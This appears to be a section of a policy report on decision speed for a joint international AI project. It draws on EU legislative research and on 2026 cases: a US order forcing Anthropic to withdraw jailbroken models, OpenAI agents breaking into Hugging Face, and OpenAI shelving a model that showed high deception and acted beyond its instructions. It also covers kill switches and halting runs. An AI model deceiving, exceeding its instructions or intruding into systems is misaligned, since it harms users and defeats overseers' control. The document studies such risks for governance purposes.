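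The same reforms also extended majority voting, so their two effects worked against each other. A reanalysis by Golub and Steunenberg (summarised in König 2008, *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*) found that the delay from cooperation outweighed the benefit of majority voting for the first eight months. The two roughly cancelled out for the next eight, and majority voting had the larger effect after that.

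Schulz and König argue that governments accepted the delay because they wanted EU law to be more democratic. A joint AI project would face a similar choice if its members required national parliaments or an elected assembly to approve certain decisions. Members cannot use the EU estimates to predict how long such approval would take, but the estimates suggest that a faster voting rule in the council may not make up for the added time.

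Since the mid-1990s, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission have recovered some of this time through informal, private meetings called trilogues. Once they agree on a text, Parliament and the Council can approve it without going through every formal reading. Golub and Ovádek note that this faster process is somewhat less transparent and less accountable to the public.

Early agreements are now normal. According to the European Parliament, 89% of laws under codecision (by then called the ordinary legislative procedure) passed at first reading in 2014–19, after about a year and a half on average. Laws that needed a second reading took much longer, but they were probably more contentious to begin with, so the difference overstates how much time an early agreement saves.

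Who negotiates may also affect how quickly a decision is made. *Time is of the essence* (Kirpsza, 2021) uses survival analysis to test whether the speed of codecision depends on the negotiators' characteristics, legislators' impatience and their ability to trade one issue against another. An AI project could let a small group of members negotiate, but the other members would need enough time and information to reject the result.

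### Does a larger council decide more slowly?

Studies disagree about how enlargement affects decision speed. Golub's 1999 study found no effect when Greece joined in 1981 or when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. The 2007 study, which used more directives and a different model, concluded that enlargement had made decisions faster. *Too big to run?* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2011) concluded that enlargement had slowed decisions, and argued that each additional member makes a decision harder to organise.

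*Business as usual* (2008) counted the laws passed instead of how long each took to pass, and found no significant long-term decline as the EU grew. Output rose and fell around the dates of enlargement because existing members acted in anticipation. A government might hurry to finish a law before newcomers could vote on it. Comparing only the months before and after an enlargement could make this change in timing look like a lasting effect.

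New members' effect on decision speed is hard to measure because they affect every proposal from the same date, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changes around that time. König raises the same objection to Golub's attempt to measure the influence of Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. Thatcher left office in 1990, the year of German reunification, so a change in speed that year could have come from either event or from something else.

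The distance between members' positions may affect decision speed more than the number of members. König's 2007 study estimated governments' positions from their parties' election manifestos and measured the distance between the two most extreme governments. Decisions on agriculture, trade and the internal market took longer when that distance was greater. The measure is rough, however. For the internal market, it counted favourable mentions of personal freedom, regional autonomy and free enterprise, which may be a poor guide to a government's view of a particular product rule.

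If this finding holds more widely, a joint AI project could add a like-minded country without losing much time. A new member that disagreed about the pace of development or the release of models would be more likely to slow the project down, even if the council stayed small.

### Do the results differ because of data or method?

Golub argued in 2007 that four earlier studies had misused survival analysis, making their conclusions unreliable. König replied in 2008 that the choice of data was a bigger problem. Golub had studied only directives, on the grounds that they contained the most important and controversial laws, while König had included all three types of legislation.

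König tested that assumption by looking at which proposals ministers had to discuss and which they approved without debate. Between mid-1987 and late 1993, ministers discussed 27% of directives and 16% of regulations. Between 1995 and early 1999, they discussed 10% of directives and 17% of regulations. Directives were therefore more controversial than regulations in the first period but less so in the second, and results for directives alone do not describe EU law as a whole.

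Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the models' opposite sign conventions. König lists majority voting among the variables whose sign changed between Golub's studies, but a negative number in the 1999 log-logistic model means less time, while a positive number in the later Cox models means a higher chance of adoption. Both results indicate that majority voting was faster. The estimated effect of Thatcher's government actually did reverse.

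Majority voting speeds up decisions in nearly every sample and model. Researchers can compare it directly with unanimity because, in any given year, the same governments handled some proposals under each rule. Enlargements and changes of government don't allow such a comparison, and their estimated effects vary with the model.

More recent data could help, though they may not answer the same questions. *A New Dataset on Legislative Decision-making in the European Union* covers 1,154 Council decisions from 2010 to 2021 and records how long each took. Most followed the ordinary legislative procedure, so there are fewer cases in which Parliament had little say.

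### Crises and other organisations

Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* (2014) compares how quickly the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe responded to crises. Hardt also interviewed their ambassadors and concluded that informal ties and trust among them sped up responses more than formal rules or resources did. Ambassadors who know one another can test a compromise by phone before anyone has to defend a position in public.

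This does not necessarily contradict the EU research, since organisations that respond to crises usually seek consensus whatever their formal rules allow. But it is hard to tell what trust causes, because ambassadors may also come to trust one another after handling a crisis well. Hardt's findings are another reason to give an AI project a resident board whose members work together every day.

Martin Binder and Jonathan Golub's *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (2020) measures an earlier stage, the time from the start of a civil conflict until it reaches the council's agenda. Some conflicts reached it within days, others took years and some never did. The interests of both the five permanent members and the elected members affected the speed, as did the number of civilian deaths and the danger to neighbouring countries. Measuring from the first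 council meeting would have left out this delay.

In *Decision-making in international organizations* (2022), Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito, Jonas Tallberg and Magnus Lundgren compared 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. They found that majority voting was associated with faster growth in the number of decisions. Delegation to international staff helped mainly where outside groups, such as charities and businesses, also had good access to the organisation. They measured annual output, so an organisation could score well by passing many routine decisions while delaying an urgent one.

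### What a joint AI project can learn from these studies

The direction of the main EU results probably carries over. A project would decide faster if no single member could block a proposal, and more slowly if another body also had to approve it. The percentages are much less useful, partly because a research council and the EU's legislature have different calendars.

For example, the council described earlier, which meets every six months, takes four months on average to take up a matter, whatever its voting rule. If majority voting lets it decide at the first meeting instead of the second, the average time to a decision falls from ten months to four, or by 60%. If members would have agreed at the first meeting anyway, majority voting saves no time. Because EU diplomats negotiate between ministers' meetings, a study of EU laws cannot show which case is more typical of an AI project.

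Governments also tend to keep unanimity for the subjects on which they most fear being outvoted, such as tax, and these would probably take longer under any rule. Schulz and König adjusted for broad policy areas, but proposals within one area can still differ greatly in difficulty. Part of the measured speed gain from majority voting may therefore come from its use on easier subjects. A project that moved its most disputed decisions to majority voting should expect a smaller gain than the estimates suggest.

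Governments can change the voting rule after they see the proposal. Golub and Ovádek traced 21 tariff proposals that the Commission had based on majority voting, and governments moved 19 of them to an article that normally required unanimity. In their larger sample, they classified each proposal by the rule the Commission had suggested, so some cases they counted as majority voting may have been decided by unanimity. That would make the benefit of majority voting look smaller than it was. The choice of easy subjects has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

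The data also leave out many failures. The Commission had withdrawn 121 of the 1,262 directives that Golub collected for the 1999 study, and the statistical analysis excluded them. The archives also have no record of laws that officials never proposed because they expected a veto. In an AI project, the equivalent would be a safety test that the director never requested because one member was sure to object. If majority voting encouraged the director to request such tests, the council's average decision time might rise, because it would be deciding harder matters.

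We also can't learn much from these studies about running a laboratory. A law that takes five months to pass can still be useful for decades, but an order to stop a training run can come too late if it takes that long. The research on crises covers decisions that are closer to this in urgency, but it concerns wars and disasters that diplomats can follow in the news. Only a few engineers might know about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model.

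A joint AI project could collect better evidence about its own decisions by recording the date of each stage, as health authorities do under the 7-1-7 target. The records would have to include requests that staff withdrew and matters still undecided. Even then, a new project would make only a few large decisions a year, too few to estimate reliably how its voting rule affected them. It would learn sooner from frequent requests, such as those for extra computing time or outside tests.

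## Which decisions a joint AI project would face, and how fast each must be taken

A joint AI project would have to stop an intruder within minutes, but could take years to settle how its members share the costs. Its decisions also differ in whether anyone can undo them.

### From minutes to years

The shortest required response times, minutes to hours, apply to halting a training run and to cutting off access after a breach. Suppose that a model's parameters fill one terabyte and an intruder copies them over a connection of ten gigabits per second:

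8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

Disconnecting the data centre after that achieves little. Stopping a run is rarely as urgent, but a model that escapes its test environment can also do damage within hours. Engineers can reverse both decisions by reconnecting users and restarting the run.

Members can usually take a few days to check the evidence of a flaw before they withdraw a released model. But each extra day gives people longer to exploit the flaw, and leaves members' own networks exposed if nobody has warned them. Members can reverse a withdrawal as long as the model runs only on the project's computers. Staff cannot take back a warning to members, but they can correct a mistaken one.

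A joint project could take weeks to decide whether to start a large training run or release a finished model, but longer delays become expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 1 data centre cost $12.9 billion. If a data centre at that price lost its value evenly over five years, each idle day would cost about $7 million. The real loss would be smaller, because engineers could use the chips for other experiments while they waited. The project can stop a training run, though it cannot recover the computing time, and it can withdraw a model that it serves from its own machines. It cannot undo the publication of a model's parameters, so members have good reason to take longer over that decision.

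A joint project can take months to decide which chips to order and where to build, because delivery takes between six months and about three years. These decisions are partly reversible, since the project could rent out chips it did not need or transfer the site, probably at a loss.

Members can take years to decide on admission, budget shares and the project's purpose. These decisions often need parliamentary approval and usually lose little of their value if they come late. Members can reverse them only through the same slow process, and a country that leaves keeps whatever its staff have learned. But if a government stole the project's secrets, the other members would need to suspend its access within hours, even if formal expulsion took another year.

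### Nine hours to withdraw two models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in less than a day. They were versions of the same model, but Anthropic had given Fable stronger safeguards and released it to the public. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Step |
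|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's export control order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
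| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes Amazon's warning and the failed talks. An Anthropic source told Axios the time of the ultimatum (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The order covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

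The government could act this fast because the Commerce Department already had the power to impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter. The legal site Just Security notes that only the breadth of this order was new. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The evidence was much weaker than the order's severity suggested. The letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside security specialist who read Amazon's report told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source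 familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of voluntarily pausing access.

Lifting the order took 19 days. In that time Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. The German broadcaster DW reports that the commerce secretary lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks.

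A joint AI project would be especially vulnerable to an order like this, because many of its engineers would be foreign nationals wherever it trained its models. If the main data centre were in the United States, one American department could send a letter barring the other members' staff from a model those members had helped pay for. The founders would need the host country to agree beforehand on how its export laws apply to the project, including in an emergency.

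### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

A person who can stop something immediately can still decide not to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI investigated suspicious activity by AI agents and let the evaluation continue.

After its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI halted some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. One large run restarted only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had found in tests that its next model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. Within days of the tests, on 7 August, it announced that it was pausing some internal work on the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber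 risk*. OpenAI released the model publicly 27 days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model also went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September and released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

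The refusal therefore delayed OpenAI's next release by about one or two months. On Epoch AI's trend, the frontier rises by one to two points in that time, which is a small loss for keeping a deceptive model away from users. A joint AI project could let its safety officer refuse a release alone, since the board can still approve it later. Approving a release deserves more scrutiny because the model may harm users before anyone withdraws it.

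### Matching each decision to a procedure

The table compares the project's decisions with the fastest suitable procedures from the earlier cases.

| Required response time | Decision | Reversible? | Procedure that has met this time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Halt a run | Yes | None | No council or board in these cases acted within hours |
| Minutes to hours | Cut off access after a breach | Yes, but stolen data stays stolen | None | Same |
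| Days | Notify members | No, but staff can correct errors | Outbreak reporting: median under 1 day in 41 events | Officials may not recognise the problem, or may report it late |
| Days | Withdraw a model | Yes, unless the parameters are public | Emergency oil release: 4 days in 2005; ECB bond purchases: 6 days | Both had their resources and powers ready |
| Weeks | Start a large run | Yes, except for computing time used | IMF loan to South Korea: 13 days | The IMF's board meets all year and followed the talks |
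| Weeks | Release a model on the project's computers | Mostly | ITU fast track: 5 weeks for an undisputed text | Members may disagree about the risk |
| Weeks | Publish a model's parameters | No | None for a decision this final | A fast vote needs earlier review |
| Months | Order chips or choose a site | Partly | CERN's council: about 2 months on average to take up a matter; EU defence loans: 69 days to adoption | Money for a grant or purchase can take over a year |
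| Years | Change budget shares, membership or purpose | With difficulty | EU budget for 2021–27: 31 months | Resources can run out while members negotiate |

Intergovernmental bodies have acted within days and weeks, so the decisions in the middle of the table, which need that speed, are less of a problem than these bodies' reputation suggests. The cases contain no comparable procedure for decisions needed within hours. Even the US government, which had no partners to consult, issued its order a day after Amazon's warning. To handle a breach, a joint AI project needs staff on duty who can act alone, or a system that disconnects the computers automatically.

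The other large gap is in funding for equipment. Even if a council approves a chip order within months, the order may still wait a year for national budgets.

### Who could decide within a week?

Published designs differ considerably. Forethought's proposal, by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the United States 52% of the votes and leaves most decisions to a simple majority. It does not list halting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could order a halt alone. MacAskill accepts this partly because it makes decisions faster.

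The proposal also gives the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches at the data centres. MacAskill intends these to prevent an American takeover of the project, but they could also stop a dangerous run. If each leader could use a switch without the others' consent, this would be the quickest way to halt a run in any of the designs, but it would also let a government shut down the project to win an unrelated dispute.

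The Centre for Future Generations would let the project's leadership order a halt, which would be fast enough to respond to a breach. An independent assessor should still certify when a model has reached a capability level that triggers new checks under the Centre's plan.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to hold back AI development. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including those for a joint project's frontier models, but its decision structure could still be useful to such a project. A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body below it would coordinate restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because changes are easier to make when fewer governments must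 consent.

A technical body can respond within a week if it may act first and the council can veto the action later. If either government can veto alone, a restriction lasts only as long as both accept it. If a veto requires both governments, neither can lift a restriction that the other wants to keep, which makes the technical body much more powerful.

Release decisions would be harder to pass under Forethought's plan. Deploying a model, publishing its parameters and setting its alignment targets (the values and limits that developers train into it) would each need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, six would have to agree. The United States could block a release, as could any four other founders. This threshold seems sensible for publishing parameters.

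The proposal does not specify whether withdrawing a model counts as a deployment decision. If it does, six founders would have to agree before the project could withdraw a faulty model, which could be dangerous. Two founders could block the withdrawal until they saw more evidence, if another two supported them. The founding agreement should make withdrawal easier than release, perhaps by letting the safety officer withdraw a model for a week without a vote.

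The voting shares also need attention. Companies may buy some of the project's equity but receive no votes for it. If they bought all of the 23% on offer, and the votes were counted only over the remaining 77%, the American share would be:

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds, so only the requirement for six founders would stop the United States from making major decisions alone. MacAskill's main text includes that requirement, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it. Members could prevent this by adding the requirement to the treaty and fixing the American share of votes at 52%, whatever companies buy.

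### One project over two years

A worked example shows how much of a project's delay comes from its council dates and how much from its money. Suppose that staff ask for new chips on 1 February 2027, under these conditions:

- The council meets on 1 June and 1 December, and papers are due a month earlier.
- Chips take six months to arrive. Unless members have committed money in advance, they release it on the 1 January after the request.
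- A training run starts when the chips arrive and takes four months. Halfway through, engineers discover a dangerous ability, which takes two weeks to fix.
- Tests of the finished model take 30 days.

With delegation, the director can approve an order within two weeks, a safety officer can halt a run the same day, and a resident board decides on release within a week. The table shows what happens with each reform alone and with both together.

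| | Fixed council dates | Delegation only | Money committed in advance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project orders chips | 1 Jan 2028 | 1 Jan 2028 | 1 June 2027 | 15 Feb 2027 |
| Run starts | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 | 1 Dec 2027 | 15 Aug 2027 |
| Engineers find the danger | 1 Sept 2028 | 1 Sept 2028 | 1 Feb 2028 | 15 Oct 2027 |
| Someone can halt the run | 1 Dec 2028, too late | 1 Sept 2028 | 1 June 2028, too late | 15 Oct 2027 |
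| Run ends | 1 Nov 2028 | 15 Nov 2028 | 1 Apr 2028 | 29 Dec 2027 |
| Earliest release decision | 1 June 2029 | 22 Dec 2028 | 1 June 2028 | 4 Feb 2028 |

If decisions must wait for fixed dates and no money is ready, the project releases nothing in its first two years. Removing both constraints would let it release a model after a year, 16 months earlier than it otherwise could. On Epoch AI's trend, the frontier would advance about 19 points in those 16 months, which is three or four model generations.

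Committing the money brings the release forward by 12 months, and delegation alone by about five. Delegation doesn't speed up the chip order, because the director still has to wait for the money. But only delegation lets anyone stop the training run in time. A project that committed the money but kept its old council procedure would train dangerous models sooner without being any better at halting them.

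The version with money but no delegation is also fragile. Its tests finish on 1 May 2028, the day papers are due for the June meeting. One more week of testing would delay the decision until December.

A well-run fixed council would do better than these dates suggest. If it could hold a special session in 12 days, as CERN did in 2022, it could halt either run with more than a month left, though engineers would have to decide what to do in the meantime. The example also leaves out disagreement, which could cause delays in all four versions. In the two versions where nobody halts the run, the council receives a finished model that still has the dangerous ability, and might well refuse to release it.

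### Waiting 60 to 90 days on purpose

Some of the time saved may be worth spending on deliberate waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that US law require developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A flaw in a model that does research could carry over into its successor, where it might be harder to find. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, and such a wait would let researchers continue with older models.

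The length of the waiting period matters for both outside review and council decisions. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, which fits within 90 days but not 60. If a council met on CERN's calendar, half of all unexpected matters would miss a 60-day limit, but only a sixth would miss a 90-day one. For the example council, which meets twice a year, two-thirds would miss even the 90-day limit. Staff could improve these odds by preparing papers before the run ends, since they know roughly when the waiting period will begin.

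Waiting also sets the project back. At the current trend, the frontier rises 2.3 to 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days. If progress is twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it rises 4.6 to 6.9 points, or about one model generation. The project would fall this far behind if its research stopped completely, so it should lose less if it keeps working with an older model.

Whether competitors also have to wait matters more than the exact length of the wait. A law that covers every American developer would leave their relative positions much the same, though foreign competitors could catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused on its own, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A complete standstill of 60 to 90 days would use a third to a half of that lead. A joint AI project that adopted the rule alone would be delayed while others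 kept working, and its members might be tempted to drop the rule the first time a competitor moved ahead.

Even so, a joint project has good reason to wait before using a much stronger model in its own research. Waiting could set the project back a few index points, but it could recover them, whereas it might not notice a hidden flaw in the model until several later models had inherited it. It has less reason to wait before an ordinary release that it can withdraw the same day.

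Members must also decide what happens when the 90-day waiting period ends. If the model goes into use automatically, a council that fails to agree has in effect approved it. If use requires a two-thirds majority, a minority can block the model indefinitely. A simple majority vote on a date fixed in advance would avoid both results, and the evaluators' report should be due a week before the vote.

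### Keeping standing authority under control

Delegation saves time by letting someone act before members have agreed, so a bad decision can take effect before they hear of it. The order of 12 June shows what can go wrong. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for when to use it. According to Axios, at least five companies besides Amazon had contacted officials before the shutdown. Companies would also lobby a joint project's safety officer, and some of them would be the project's competitors.

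Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the law sets out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. A joint AI project could meet that condition without slowing its first response. The safety officer would halt a run or withdraw a model at once, give the board written reasons within 24 hours, and face a vote within a week, with the run stopped until then.

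The director's spending needs a different kind of limit, because a signed contract is harder to reverse than a halt. The council could cap the size of each order and the total the director may spend before the next meeting. It should also keep the power to halt separate from the power to spend, because a director who held both could stop a disputed run, spend the reserve on a different one, and commit members to a choice they had never discussed. Nobody should have standing authority to publish a model's parameters.

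Temporary powers can also become permanent through habit. If the board confirmed every halt without looking closely, its weekly vote would not check the officer's power. An annual outside review of a few past decisions, including the officer's decisions not to act, would give members some idea of whether the board was doing its job. OpenAI's staff decided in June not to act, and a review that covered only halts would have missed that decision.

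These controls all fail if the same member can use them and also judges whether they were used properly. Under Forethought's shares, the United States could order a halt with 52% of the votes, and the other members could not outvote it to restart the run. The founders could solve this by letting six of the nine members end a halt, with each member having one vote regardless of equity.
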